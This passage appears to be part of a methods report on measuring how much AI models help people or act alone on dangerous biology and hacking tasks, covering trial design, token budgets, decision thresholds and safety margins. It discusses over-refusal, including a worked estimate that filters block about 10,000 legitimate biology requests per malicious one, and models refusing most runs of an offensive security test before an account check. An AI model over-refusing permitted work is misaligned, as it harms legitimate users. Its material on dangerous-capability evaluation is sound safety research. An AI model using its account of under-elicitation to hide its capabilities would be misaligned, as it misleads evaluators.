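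A cheaper option is to train everyone thoroughly and test only the effect of access. Evaluators would not learn how much the training contributed, but they would get a better estimate of what a practised attacker could do. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend varying other conditions that could increase uplift, including scaffolds, the amount of computation and extra training of the model itself. A factorial trial of all these would be very large, so evaluators should first test the model alone to find the one or two that seem to matter most.

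### When the model or the threat changes

Paskov and colleagues describe nine difficulties. The only one they consider specific to systems like chatbots is that the model can change during the study. One interviewee noticed that a model had begun refusing more requests, though its name hadn't changed, and the research team could no longer get the earlier version.

If a model update reaches the whole assisted group at once, the comparison with the internet group is still fair, but the result combines the effects of two versions. If it reaches some participants before others, differences between participants may come from the version they used. The best solution is for the developer to guarantee in writing that it will keep one version available until the study ends. Otherwise, researchers should run a fixed set of test questions every day to detect changes. They could also recruit in batches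 and randomise within each one, so they can estimate the gain separately before and after a change.

Even a perfectly stable trial covers only the task it used. An attacker may have several ways to cause the same harm, and finding no uplift on one does not rule out uplift on the others. Vaccaro and colleagues propose rating tasks on features such as the expertise, tools and time they require, then checking whether uplift on one safe task predicts uplift on similar ones. Researchers would use a safe task to draw conclusions about a dangerous one only after this check. The idea is sensible, but the suggested standard is weak. In the main proposal, a safe task must explain at least 25% of the variation in performance on other tasks. In an appendix, they accept a correlation of 0.25, which would explain only about 6%.

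They also suggest predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, so that developers need a new human trial only when the forecast looks worrying or as an occasional check. Their formula is a weighted sum of the scores, with weights estimated from past trials. But their review of published studies lists only nine estimates of the uplift ratio, from five studies with different tasks and scoring, which is too little data to estimate several weights reliably. For now, such a forecast could help a developer decide which model to test first, but a low forecast would be a poor reason to skip the trial.

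## Experiments that vary how much the model is used

Randomly assigning access to a model shows whether having it helps. To show that using it more helps more, researchers have to set how much participants use it, or at least randomly encourage them to use it more or less. Otherwise, if only heavy users succeed, the reason may be that skill, persistence or early success led them to use the model more.

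### Why a gradient is weak evidence on its own

A gradient is an outcome that rises steadily with the dose. In *The Environment and Disease* (1965), the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill listed a gradient as the fifth of nine things to consider before concluding that an exposure causes a disease. His example was the yearly death rate from lung cancer among doctors, which was 0.07 per 1,000 in non-smokers, 0.57 in those who smoked 1 to 14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 at 15 to 24 and 2.27 at 25 or more. Hill thought this rise added a great deal to the simpler finding that smokers had a higher death rate than non-smokers.

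He also warned that none of the nine could settle the matter alone. Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, are particularly cautious about gradients because a confounder can easily produce one. In their example, overcrowding leads people to drink more and also causes tuberculosis, so tuberculosis could rise with every extra drink even if alcohol had no effect. A real effect can also show no gradient, for example if it appears only after the exposure passes a threshold.

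The smoking evidence was unusually strong because the heaviest smokers died of lung cancer at 32 times the rate of non-smokers. Hill argued that any other trait that could explain so large a difference should be easy to detect. Heavy chatbot users might succeed only two or three times as often as light users, which ordinary differences in skill could explain. Hill also argued that the strongest support for causation may come from changing the exposure and seeing whether the outcome changes.

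### How drug trials set the dose

Drug developers routinely test several doses of a drug. FDA's *Dose-Response Information to Support Drug Registration* (1994), the US drug regulator's edition of the international guideline ICH E4, describes the standard design, in which researchers randomly assign each patient to one of several fixed doses, usually at least two plus a placebo. Comparing one dose with a placebo can show that a drug works, but not how the response changes with the dose.

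The guideline also explains how a trial that varies the dose can still mislead. If doctors raise the dose only for patients who aren't improving, the patients who respond worst end up on the highest dose, and the drug appears to work worst at that dose. An uplift trial would make the same mistake if it gave extra prompts to participants who were stuck. If everyone's dose rises on a fixed schedule instead, researchers cannot separate the effect of a higher dose from the effect of more time. For example, if participants could send 5 prompts a day in the first week and 50 in the fourth, the later results would also reflect three weeks of practice.

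A trial can establish an upward trend across all the doses without showing that each dose has a larger effect than the one below it. This takes far fewer people, but it does not show that the lowest dose has an effect. FDA asks for separate evidence of that before anyone recommends the lowest dose. A developer that wanted to limit users to a few prompts as a safeguard would instead need evidence that so little use gives no meaningful help.

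### A trial with four groups

Suppose researchers recruit novices for a harmless but difficult four-week biology task. They sort the recruits by skill, then randomly assign each person within a skill level to one of four groups. Everyone can use the internet.

| Group | Access to the model | Coaching |
|---|---|---|
| No model | None | None |
| Capped use | 100 prompts in total | None |
| Free use | Unlimited | None |
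| Free use with coaching | Unlimited | Two days of training, then weekly advice on questioning the model and checking its answers |

The coaches know nothing about the task, so they cannot help with it directly. But coaching may improve people's prompts as well as increase their number, so we can't assume that the coached group differs only in how much it uses the model.

Before the trial starts, the researchers write down which groups they will compare. The difference between the free-use group and the no-model group measures the effect of ordinary access. Comparing the capped-use group with the no-model group shows whether a little use helps, and comparing the free-use group with the capped-use group shows whether further use adds anything. The researchers also test for a trend across these three groups. Comparing the coached group with the free-use group shows what coaching adds, and comparing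 the coached group with the no-model group gives the best estimate of what a practised attacker might gain.

The table shows some possible results, with invented success rates:

| No model | Capped | Free | Coached | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 40% | 40% | The model helps only people who use it beyond the cap |
| 20% | 40% | 40% | 40% | A little use gives the full benefit |
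| 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | More use helps, and coaching helps further |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% | Only coached people benefit, or the coaching helps even without the model |
| 20% | 40% | 25% | 40% | Unlimited use leads people astray, and coaching prevents it |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | The model does not help, or the trial could not detect its help |

Real results would be noisier. With 80 people in a group, a measured success rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so the researchers could easily mistake the first pattern for the third.

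The sample needed depends on which comparison matters. These figures use the earlier formula for 80% power at the usual threshold, and the success rates in the third pattern:

| Comparison | Success rates | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Coached against no model | 20% and 50% | 36 |
| Free use against no model | 20% and 40% | 80 |
| Capped use against no model | 20% and 30% | 290 |
| Free use against capped use | 30% and 40% | 355 |
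| Coached against free use | 40% and 50% | 385 |

The trend test also needs about 80 people per group. A trial of 320 people could therefore show that access helps and that success rises with permitted use. Answering every question in the table would take about 1,540 people.

The researchers could split the significance threshold equally between the two comparisons with the no-model group, which would raise the sample needed for free use from 80 per group to about 95. Testing the coached group only if ordinary free use gave a significant result would be a mistake, because in the fourth pattern the researchers would stop before finding the danger.

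A developer in a hurry could run only the no-model and coached groups, with about 70 people in total. The AIDS drug AZT is a precedent for starting with a high dose. According to the FDA, regulators first approved it based on high-dose studies because patients urgently needed a treatment. Later studies found that lower doses worked as well and were much easier to tolerate. An uplift trial that tested only heavy use would likewise reveal a large danger quickly, but it wouldn't show how little use is enough to create that danger.

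### Separating coaching from the model

The researchers can add a fifth group that gets only the coaching, to find out whether coaching helps even without the model. This completes the factorial design described earlier and lets them estimate the interaction, which is how much more access helps coached people than uncoached people. Detecting an interaction as large as the average gain takes about four times as many participants as detecting the average gain itself.

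For example, suppose 400 people are divided equally among the four combinations of access and coaching, with success rates around 30%. The estimate of the average gain from access compares 200 people with 200 others, and its standard error (the typical size of the random error in an estimate) is about 4.6 percentage points. The estimate of the interaction combines four groups of 100, and its standard error is twice as large, about 9.2 points. Reducing that to 4.6 points would require 1,600 people, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size.

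### When a cap changes nothing

A cap on prompts has no effect on people who would have stayed below it. Suppose the cap is 100 prompts, only 30% of people would exceed it, and the extra prompts would raise their success rate from 20% to 40%. Everyone else succeeds 40% of the time in either group. The overall success rates are then 34% with the cap and 40% without it. Heavy users gain 20 points from the extra prompts, but the gap between the groups is only 6 points, and a trial would need about 1,000 people per group to detect it.

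A pilot study can show how much people use the model without a limit, so that the researchers can choose a cap most people would reach. If 90% would reach it and the benefit beyond it were the same, the gap would be 18 points and 100 people per group would be enough. The FDA suggests a planned interim analysis for trials whose doses may be wrong. In an uplift trial, the researchers could check early usage without looking at success rates, which would avoid raising the risk of a false positive.

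They can also make the comparison more precise by telling everyone at the start that access might end, but not revealing the limit until people in the capped group reach it. The two groups would then have the same experience up to the hundredth prompt. Comparing only the people in each group who got that far would be fair, because the cap could not have influenced who did. In the first example, this would take about 270 participants per group instead of 1,000. It would not work with a daily cap, because people would discover the cap on the first day and begin rationing their prompts.

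The researchers should analyse people by the limit they received, even if they used less than it allowed. Regrouping them by the number of prompts they sent would bring back the confounding that random assignment removed.

### Randomised encouragement

Researchers can't always control how much people use a model, especially outside a laboratory. They can instead encourage randomly chosen people to use it more, for example through coaching or reminders, and estimate the effect of heavy use from the resulting difference in usage.

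Suppose 30% of uncoached people use a model heavily and 12% succeed at a task. Among coached people, 70% use it heavily and 18% succeed. The participants fall into three types:

| Type | Share of people | Use without coaching | Use with coaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would be heavy users anyway | 30% | Heavy | Heavy |
| Moved by coaching | 40% | Light | Heavy |
| Would be light users anyway | 30% | Light | Light |

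In every 1,000 people, coaching produces 60 extra successes and moves 400 people to heavy use. If all the extra successes come from those 400, heavy use raised their success rate by 60 ÷ 400, or 15 percentage points. In general,

effect of heavy use among people moved = difference in success ÷ difference in heavy use

Here that is 6 ÷ 40, or 15 points. The calculation uses the same logic as the earlier correction for people who ignore the model or obtain it secretly.

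The 15-point estimate assumes that coaching affects success only by moving people to heavy use. Shimonovich and colleagues describe random assignment similarly, as something that changes the exposure and affects the outcome only through it. If coaching also adds 2 points to everyone's success rate by making them more confident, only 4 of the 6 points come from heavy use, and the true effect among those moved is 10 points instead of 15. Each point that coaching adds other than through heavy use inflates the estimate by 2.5 points.

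Good coaching will probably break this assumption because it teaches people to write better prompts and spot bad answers, so even people who were already heavy users may do better. Coaching may also move people from very little use to moderate use, which could help them without making them "heavy" users. The 6-point difference would still be a fair estimate of coaching's effect on people with access, but evaluators couldn't attribute all of it to heavier use. Simple reminders are a better form of encouragement because they teach nothing. Paying people for each prompt would also raise usage, but many of the prompts might be worthless.

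The method also assumes that coaching does not discourage anyone from using the model heavily, and that coached participants do not pass on what they learned to uncoached participants. The second assumption could easily fail if participants work in the same room.

Even if all the assumptions hold, the estimate is imprecise. Detecting the difference between 12% and 18% takes about 550 people per group. With groups of that size, the 95% interval for the 15-point effect would run from about 4 to 26 points. If the encouragement raised heavy use only from 30% to 40%, the same effect would change overall success by 1.5 points, and detecting that change would take about 7,700 people per group.

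The result also applies only to people who change their behaviour when encouraged. It leaves out people who would have used the model heavily anyway, who are probably more like a determined attacker.

### Assigned budgets and shortened runs

When a model works alone, evaluators can directly control how much it is used by giving separate runs different token budgets. They can also do one set of long runs and count how many had succeeded by each smaller budget, as in the cumulative success curve.

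The second method is much cheaper. Suppose a model succeeds on one task in 30% of runs within 10 million tokens and 40% within 50 million. In a set of long runs, the gain is simply the 10% of runs that succeed between those two points. The variance of the estimated gain, a measure of its random error, is

- (0.10 × 0.90) ÷ n, or 0.09 ÷ n, from n shortened long runs
- (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.60) ÷ n, or 0.45 ÷ n, from n separate runs at each budget

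So 100 long runs measure the gain as precisely as 500 short runs and 500 long ones.

Cutting a run short can give a wrong estimate of how a model performs on a smaller token budget if the model adjusts its approach to the budget it is given. A model told it has 50 million tokens may spend the first 15 million surveying a network, so if the evaluators cut the run off at 10 million, it will have achieved nothing. If it had been told the limit was 10 million, it might have attacked at once and succeeded. It might also have submitted its best guess before the tokens ran out, while a shortened run with no answer counts as a failure. Shortening the run would then understate what the model can do with a small budget and overstate the gain from a large one.

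*Beyond Success Rate*, a July 2026 study of security tests, illustrates both methods. The researchers set limits in dollars and did not tell the models what those limits were, so the models could not pace themselves to them. They then replayed each finished run and counted it as a failure, or gave it no points, if it had cost more than $0.80:

| Model | Cybench (offence), $0.80 and full run | Gain in points (95% interval) | BOTS v1 (defence), $0.80 and full run | Gain in points (95% interval) |
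|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5%, 94.0% | 2.6 (0.0 to 6.0) | 74.1%, 81.0% | 6.9 (1.6 to 13.6) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6%, 74.4% | 18.8 (10.3 to 29.1) | 91.3%, 93.9% | 2.6 (0.0 to 7.1) |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1%, 86.3% | 10.3 (4.3 to 17.1) | 73.0%, 73.0% | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.0) |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 43.9%, 43.9% | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.0) | 73.8%, 77.8% | 4.0 (0.0 to 9.6) |

The researchers conclude that a larger budget helps more with offence than with defence. The table only partly supports this. GPT-5.5 gained more on the defensive test, and the gains for GPT-5.5 on Cybench and Claude Opus 4.8 on BOTS were small because both models already scored above 90% there. The researchers point out that the zero for DeepSeek v4 Pro on Cybench is an artefact, because they had capped the original runs at $0.75 and an $0.80 limit could not cut any of them short.

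They also made one comparison between separate runs. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending limit on BOTS from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score from 73.0% to 73.9%, and the interval for the gain ran from −4.9 to 6.9 points. The researchers treat this as their cleanest direct test of a larger budget, but the higher limit barely changed how much the model was used. The lower limit hardly restricted the runs, which cost about $0.47 on average under it and $0.42 under the higher one. A limit of 250 messages also ended 8 of the 93 runs under the lower budget and 14 of 93 under the higher one, so some runs may have stopped before they could use the extra money.

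Results from separate runs can also differ because conditions changed between them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4% on Cybench in one set of runs, when it refused about nine runs in ten, and 87.2% in a later set, after the researchers' account had passed an OpenAI verification check. If the researchers had used a small budget in the first set and a large one in the second, they might have attributed the 78-point gain to the budget. Evaluators should therefore run the different budgets in random order over the same days.

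Evaluators can get most of the benefit of both methods by using a set of long runs to plot the whole curve, then checking one or two smaller budgets with separate runs in which the model knows its limit. If the model does clearly better in the separate runs than in the long runs cut off at the same budget, evaluators should trust the separate runs, because an attacker could also tell the model its limit.

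### Telling a threshold, a steady rise and a plateau apart

Three very different curves can look identical if the researchers test only zero and one high dose. Here are three invented examples for a trial that gives each group a different total number of prompts:

| | 0 prompts | 50 | 150 | 300 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 10% | 13% | 18% | 25% | 40% |
| Early plateau | 10% | 26% | 34% | 38% | 40% |
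| Threshold | 10% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 40% |

Results from the middle groups show whether the benefit has a plateau or a threshold. A limit of 150 prompts would remove the whole benefit if there is a threshold, but it would do little to protect anyone if there is a plateau, because most of the benefit would come from the first 50 prompts.

The European Medicines Agency's *Qualification Opinion of MCP-Mod as an efficient statistical methodology* (2014) endorses MCP-Mod (multiple comparison procedure – modelling) for trials in which nobody knows the shape of the dose-response curve in advance. Before the trial, researchers write down several plausible shapes. Afterwards they test the data for a trend of each shape, allowing for the number of tests. If at least one trend is significant, they fit the curves and use the best one, or an average of several, to estimate the response at each dose.

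Each trend test is a weighted sum of the groups' success rates. For the threshold curve in the table, suitable weights are −2 for each of the three lowest doses and +3 for each of the two highest. The weights add to zero, so the expected sum is zero if the dose makes no difference, and it is large if success jumps between 150 and 300 prompts. If the threshold curve is correct, this test needs about 13 people per group, or more if other shapes are also tested. Comparing only the 0-prompt and 600-prompt groups would take about 29 per group.

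Detecting a trend is much easier than estimating the shape of the dose-response curve. With 13 people in a group, a success rate of 34% has a margin of error of about 26 points either way. Reducing the margin to 10 points takes about 85 people per group. EMA also warns that samples large enough to detect a dose-response relationship are usually unsuitable for estimating its shape. Counting zero as a dose level, it sets a minimum of three levels for the trend test and four for fitting a curve. It also cites a rule of thumb of four to seven doses above zero, spread over more than a tenfold range. The four-group trial described earlier has only three levels of permitted use, which is enough to test for a trend but not to fit a curve.

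The choice of axis can also mislead. If each doubling of the budget adds 5 points, the curve is straight on a logarithmic axis but seems to flatten on a linear one. A flat stretch may also come from a turn limit or timeout, as McFadyen and colleagues warn, or from testing only doses so high that more use adds little. In the plateau example, groups with 300, 450 and 600 prompts would score almost the same, and only a comparison with the group without a model would show that the model helped.

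A group's success rate can rise steadily with the number of prompts even if each person's chances jump at a single point, because that point may vary widely between people. One person may need 40 prompts to find a crucial mistake and another may need 400. A smooth average curve therefore does not mean that each extra prompt helps everybody a little.

### When extrapolation fails

Even a well-established gradient can have an uncertain shape. Hill described the rise in lung cancer with smoking as linear. Doll and Peto (1978), in *Cigarette smoking and bronchial carcinoma*, followed British doctors for 20 years and found that it curved upwards. In their formula, the rate for smokers of a given age is proportional to

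(cigarettes per day + 6)²

A straight line through the formula's values at 10 and 20 cigarettes a day would underestimate the rate at 40 by nearly 30%. Doll and Peto also cautioned that serious systematic biases could affect the shape they found. Their formula covers only people who smoked at most 40 a day.

For uplift, the disagreement beyond the tested doses can be much larger. At 1,200 prompts, the steady rise in the table would give a success rate of 70% and the plateau about 41%. At 2,000 prompts, the steady rise would give 110%, which is impossible. According to the EMA, MCP-Mod can estimate the response between tested doses more reliably than the usual pairwise comparisons, but its proponents do not recommend extrapolating beyond the tested range.

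A threshold above the tested range is the most dangerous case, because it doesn't show in the data. In the threshold example, a trial that stopped at 150 prompts would measure 10% success in every group, however many people took part. A real example is AISI's simulated company network, where no model completed the attack with a limit below 30 million tokens.

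## Choosing an action before the answer is known

A rigorous uplift trial takes months, but AI companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Righetti, who helped run the Active Site trial, made this point for METR in February 2026 and noted that four new leading models had come out during the trial. Developers therefore often have to decide on safeguards while the evidence is still ambiguous.

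### Comparing the two possible mistakes

A developer can put safeguards on a model that didn't need them, at a cost C in engineering work, lost sales and refused requests from legitimate scientists. Or it can leave a dangerous model without them and allow a loss L that they would have averted. (L is the saving left after subtracting the safeguards' own cost.) If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, the expected cost of adding safeguards needlessly is (1 − p) × C, and the expected cost of wrongly leaving them out is p × L. Adding them is the better choice when p × L is larger, which happens when

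p > C ÷ (C + L)

If L equals C, the developer should act when danger is more likely than not. If L is 99 times C, the developer should act whenever the probability of danger is above 1%.

Doctors have long used the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. In *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) give the threshold probability as 1 ÷ (1 + benefit ÷ harm), so a treatment whose benefit is nine times its harm is worth giving when the chance of disease is above 10%. They surveyed 41 people, nearly all practising physicians, and fewer chose to treat as the ratio of benefit to harm fell. But a model that included intuition and regret explained the choices better than the rule alone, even though the survey included the threshold. Developers may be no more consistent, so they have good reason to choose their threshold before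 seeing the results.

Suppose evaluators start with a 5% probability that a model is dangerous, then get a test result that is three times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one. The odds of danger rise from 5:95 to 15:95, a probability of about 14%. The evaluators still think the model is probably harmless, but if the bar for adding safeguards is a 1% probability of danger, they should add them. Treating a model as past a threshold because evaluators cannot rule out that it is past it is called precautionary classification.

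In this example, the initial 5% probability was already enough to justify safeguards. To bring it below 1%, a reassuring result would have to be more than five times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one. The main Active Site result, with four successes in the assisted group and five in the other, is only about two and a half times as likely if models made no difference as if they doubled the odds of success. Someone who had given such a doubling a 5% chance should still give it about 2%.

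The answer also depends on whose losses count. A company bears most of C itself, while other people would suffer most of the harm from an attack. If the company counted only a twentieth of L, its threshold would rise from 1% to about 17%, and it would release the model in the example without safeguards.

### Leaky safeguards and disputed probabilities

Few safeguards avert the whole loss. Suppose a dangerous model would cause a loss of 100 times C if nobody restricted it:

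| Share of the loss that safeguards avert | Saving after their cost | Act when danger is more likely than |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99C | 1% |
| Half | 49C | 2% |
| A tenth | 9C | 10% |
| A hundredth | Nothing | Never worthwhile |

Safeguards that avert only a tenth of the loss are still worth their cost at a probability of 14%, but at 5% they would have to avert at least a fifth.

Experts in one survey expected safeguards to remove about nine-tenths of the epidemic risk that AI could add. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if companies also kept their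 models private and resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards), and major economies required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. A single developer can expect a smaller reduction from its own safeguards, because it cannot impose DNA screening or control its rivals' models.

People also disagree about the probabilities. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to estimate the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. A quarter of them answered 0.005% or less, and another quarter answered 1% or more, at least 200 times as high.

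If the experts are equally credible, the developer should use the average of their probabilities, because the expected loss is proportional to the probability. Averaging 0.1% and 10% gives about 5%, far above a 1% bar. The rule is therefore sensitive to a single alarming guess. Even if the more worried expert got only a tenth of the weight, the average would be about 1.1%, still above the bar. Evaluators should ask for the reasoning behind extreme numbers and check the forecasters' records. They should also try a range of probabilities, since the dispute doesn't matter if every value in the range leads to the same action.

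People will also disagree about C and L. Doctors have discussed such thresholds since 1975, but *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports no consensus on the best way to set them, partly because doctors and patients weigh risks and benefits differently. A developer can at least publish the ratio it uses so that others can challenge it.

### Setting the trigger below the feared level

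*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate than the risk it poses. In practice, a developer therefore needs a test score that triggers safeguards, and it should set that score below the level it considers dangerous to leave a safety margin.

For example, suppose a developer fears a model that could succeed at 40% of a set of hacking tasks in an attacker's hands, and its next full evaluation is six months away:

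| Allowance | Trigger after the allowance |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Better tools and further training may add 10 points within six months | 30% |
| The test draws out only 80% of what an attacker could get | 24% |
| Chance may lower the score in a test of 100 runs | 17% |

With the final trigger, a model that has reached the danger line would be missed only about 4% of the time. But the trigger is less than half the danger line, so it will also flag many models that are not dangerous. With 1,000 runs instead of 100, the developer could raise the trigger to about 22%, which would reduce the margin and cause fewer false alarms.

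The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for AI developers, calls for a safety margin that covers later gains in capability, under-elicitation and the possibility that safeguards fail. It also mentions the accuracy of similar past assessments, which developers can use to check their margins. If a company allowed for a gain of 10 points last time and the gain was 20, its margin was too small.

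Margins should also change with the pace of progress. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a developer whose "alert thresholds" are meant to warn that a model may reach a dangerous level before its next assessment. The developer may adjust the thresholds, or test more often, if progress makes the margin too small. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends testing both at the critical level and within a margin of it, so that evaluators can see when a model is getting close.

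Developers can also be too cautious by counting the same uncertainty twice. If evaluators have already allowed for weak elicitation and future progress when estimating the probability of danger, they should compare that probability with the bar without adding a further margin.

### What a formal model shows about late detection

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, studied how gaps in testing delay the discovery that a model has crossed a threshold. They put dangers on a scale from 0 to 10 and treat the most severe danger that the tests detect as a lower bound on what the model can do. If the tests have a constant detection rate k, the chance of missing a model that is d units past the threshold is

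e^(−k × d)

In the paper's example, the danger threshold is 5 and models become one unit more dangerous at each step. A strong testing programme detects the threshold crossing half a step late on average. A programme with a quarter of that detection rate is 1.5 steps late, and it misses the crossing altogether just under 10% of the time.

The results get much worse if evaluators have few tests for dangers above level 6. The weaker programme then misses the crossing 40% of the time, compared with about 10% for the stronger one. If the threshold is in the range with few tests, even the stronger programme misses the crossing more than 80% of the time. Evaluators have more chances to notice the crossing if the threshold is lower.

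The model assumes that tests never raise false alarms, which makes extra caution appear to have no downside, so it can't be used to show that a lower threshold is always better. Bova and colleagues also chose the detection rates for illustration and acknowledge that estimating them from real evaluations is difficult. The model gives a good reason to build tests on both sides of a threshold, but it can't be used to determine how wide a safety margin should be.

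It also shows that evaluators who test only for dangers just beyond current models fall further behind over time. If they test only around a distant threshold, they may not see models approaching it, and then have little time to prepare safeguards. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the testing budget between the two.

### Whether another study is worth the wait

Waiting for another study makes sense only if some possible result would change the action. Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues applied this principle to patients with fever in Burkina Faso in *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* (2013). For people aged five and over in the rainy season, they calculated that a malaria test was useful if the probability of malaria was between 3% and 61%. Below 3%, even a positive test would not justify treatment, and above 61%, even a negative test would not make it safe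 to withhold treatment. The actual probability was 25%, so testing made sense.

Untreated malaria is much more dangerous for children under five, and the upper limit for them was only 3.2%. Their actual probability was 63%, so nurses should treat them without waiting for a test. These limits were calculated without costs. When Bisoffi and colleagues included costs, testing was no longer worthwhile in the rainy season for either age group.

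The same reasoning applies to an uplift trial. Suppose the probability of danger is 14%, the developer would remove the safeguards only if it fell below 1%, and the trial has the usual 5% false-alarm rate. If a trial with 80% power finds no uplift, the probability falls to about 3%, which is still too high. The developer would keep the safeguards whatever the trial found, so it has no reason to wait for the result before deciding. If a trial with 95% power finds no uplift, the probability falls to about 0.8%, and the developer could remove them. This is a practical reason for the 95% power that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend.

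Even the larger trial may be worth less than it costs. It would usually let the developer remove needless safeguards, but it would occasionally clear a dangerous model, a mistake that costs 99 times as much as keeping needless safeguards. In this example, the trial is worth about 15% of C, or about $1.5 million if needless safeguards would cost $10 million. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million. A trial that informs decisions about several models could easily be worth more. Righetti also argues that the Active Site trial settled part of a long dispute about how well novices do unaided, which will help researchers interpret later trials.

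Forecasts can show in advance how far a result is likely to move opinion. After Parry and colleagues told 65 of their forecasters the Active Site results, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The median forecast was 0.7% if a future trial found that models made novices five times as likely to succeed, and 0.3% if it found no such gain. If an outbreak costs $1 trillion, that difference amounts to $4 billion a year in expected losses. But a developer that would choose the same safeguards at 0.3% and 0.7% should not wait for the trial.

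### Steps that developers can and cannot undo

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can later strengthen the filters, restrict suspicious accounts or withdraw the model. Once the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), anyone can copy the model and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall it.

This difference changes how probable danger must be to justify restricting the model. Suppose a dangerous, unrestricted model causes a loss of 10 times C every six months, and six months of precautions cost C. If the developer will discover the mistake through a trial after six months, it should restrict the model when the probability of danger exceeds 10%. If it publishes the weights and people use them for five years, the loss is 100 times C, and the threshold for withholding them is 1%. At a probability of 5%, the developer could reasonably offer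 the model through its own servers without extra safeguards until the trial ends, but it should not publish the weights yet, since it can still do so later.

Staged access works the same way. A developer can start with a small group of vetted users and admit more people if monitoring finds no problems. But even these releases are only partly reversible, because anyone who has obtained useful instructions will keep them after the developer withdraws the model.

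Righetti's first proposal is to run uplift trials about every six months and use quicker benchmark tests to assess each new model in between. The trials would show whether the benchmarks still predict what people can do. He accepts that a developer may then operate at elevated risk for a few months, and limits the proposal to releases that the developer can reverse and that have a low likelihood of misuse. He also warns that a trial may underestimate real-world ability, partly because other people may take months to build useful tools around a model.

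Six months is a long time when new models arrive every few weeks. He mentions a continuous trial as one remedy, with new participants trying each new model as it appears. The main obstacle is the need for experienced staff, because the Active Site trial took four people more than a year. Adding another model to an existing trial is much easier, since most of the costs are fixed.

Second, he proposes that companies build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them. Recent filters for weapons-related requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop. A company that starts only after an alarming result must either delay the release or go ahead without adequate protection. Using the filters early also gives the company time to correct wrongful refusals with customers' help. If this halves C, the bar in the earlier example falls from 1% to about 0.5%, so better filters justify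 earlier action.

Companies may hesitate to build a filter if they expect pressure to use it at full strength forever. They can reduce this risk by deciding in advance which results would make them switch it on, strengthen it or turn it off.

### Weak signals and false alarms

People who want to act on weak signals have a strong argument when the possible harm is severe, because the decision rule then favours safeguards even if danger is unlikely. They can also point to pressure inside companies. Bova and colleagues warn that staff, especially before a deadline, may dismiss early warnings as false positives and then spend their remaining effort justifying the dismissal.

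Others worry about acting on poor evidence. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes a 2023 exercise in which three small groups of students used chatbots to explore how to plan a biological attack. In a later RAND study with 45 participants, groups were randomly assigned to work with or without a model. The plans made with a model did not score significantly higher. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* also stresses that biological knowledge is only one part of what an attacker needs. These are good reasons to demand a comparison group before claiming uplift. But a study that small could easily miss a moderate effect, so the RAND result is only weak evidence that the models were safe.

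False alarms also harm people. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes BioTIER, a benchmark with 398 high-risk requests that a model should refuse and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. It cautions that a high refusal rate does not measure the harm done by refusing legitimate biology requests. That harm can be large because malicious requests are so rare. If 10 in a million requests are malicious, a filter that wrongly blocks 1% of the legitimate ones will stop about 10,000 of them to catch at most 10 malicious ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm those 10 could do and how much the other users lose, since a vaccine researcher may lose weeks over a refusal that only sends a student to a textbook.

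Too many false alarms can also make a threshold meaningless. If a developer runs ten independent tests and each has a 10% chance of flagging a harmless model, 65% of harmless models will trigger at least one alarm. Even if every dangerous model triggers one too, an alarm raises a 5% probability of danger to only about 7.5%. Staff will reasonably start to ignore the alarms. If the developer repeats any test that raises an alarm, using new tasks, the share of harmless models that fail the same test twice falls to about 10%. The developer can use a temporary safeguard that is easy to apply while it repeats the test.

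### A procedure for each ambiguous result

Before the first test, evaluators should write down the threshold, the temporary safeguard, the follow-up check and a deadline for completing that check. Without a deadline, the temporary safeguard could easily become permanent. The safeguard should stay in place until the check is complete. If it expired automatically, a company could avoid it by delaying the check.

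| Result | Temporary safeguard | Cheapest useful check | Lift the safeguard if | Confirm it if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only at a high dose | Token and session limits for unvetted users, with monitoring for work split between accounts | Inspect the successful runs by hand | The successes were scoring errors or needed help that an attacker would not have | A genuine success came at a price an attacker could pay |
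| Success in only one domain | A filter for that domain | Repeat the test with new tasks, and check that the tests in other domains worked | The gain disappears in a repeat with 95% power | The gain appears again |
| A null result with a wide interval | The previous model's safeguards and staged access | Measure an earlier step that many unaided people can reach | The new interval excludes the largest tolerable gain | The new result shows a gain larger than that |
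| Conflicting tests | The safeguards that the more alarming test would justify | Compare where people or models failed in each test | The alarming test had a serious fault, or the model cannot help with an obstacle that an attacker would also face | The reassuring result came from a fault in the test or a weakness that newer models lack |

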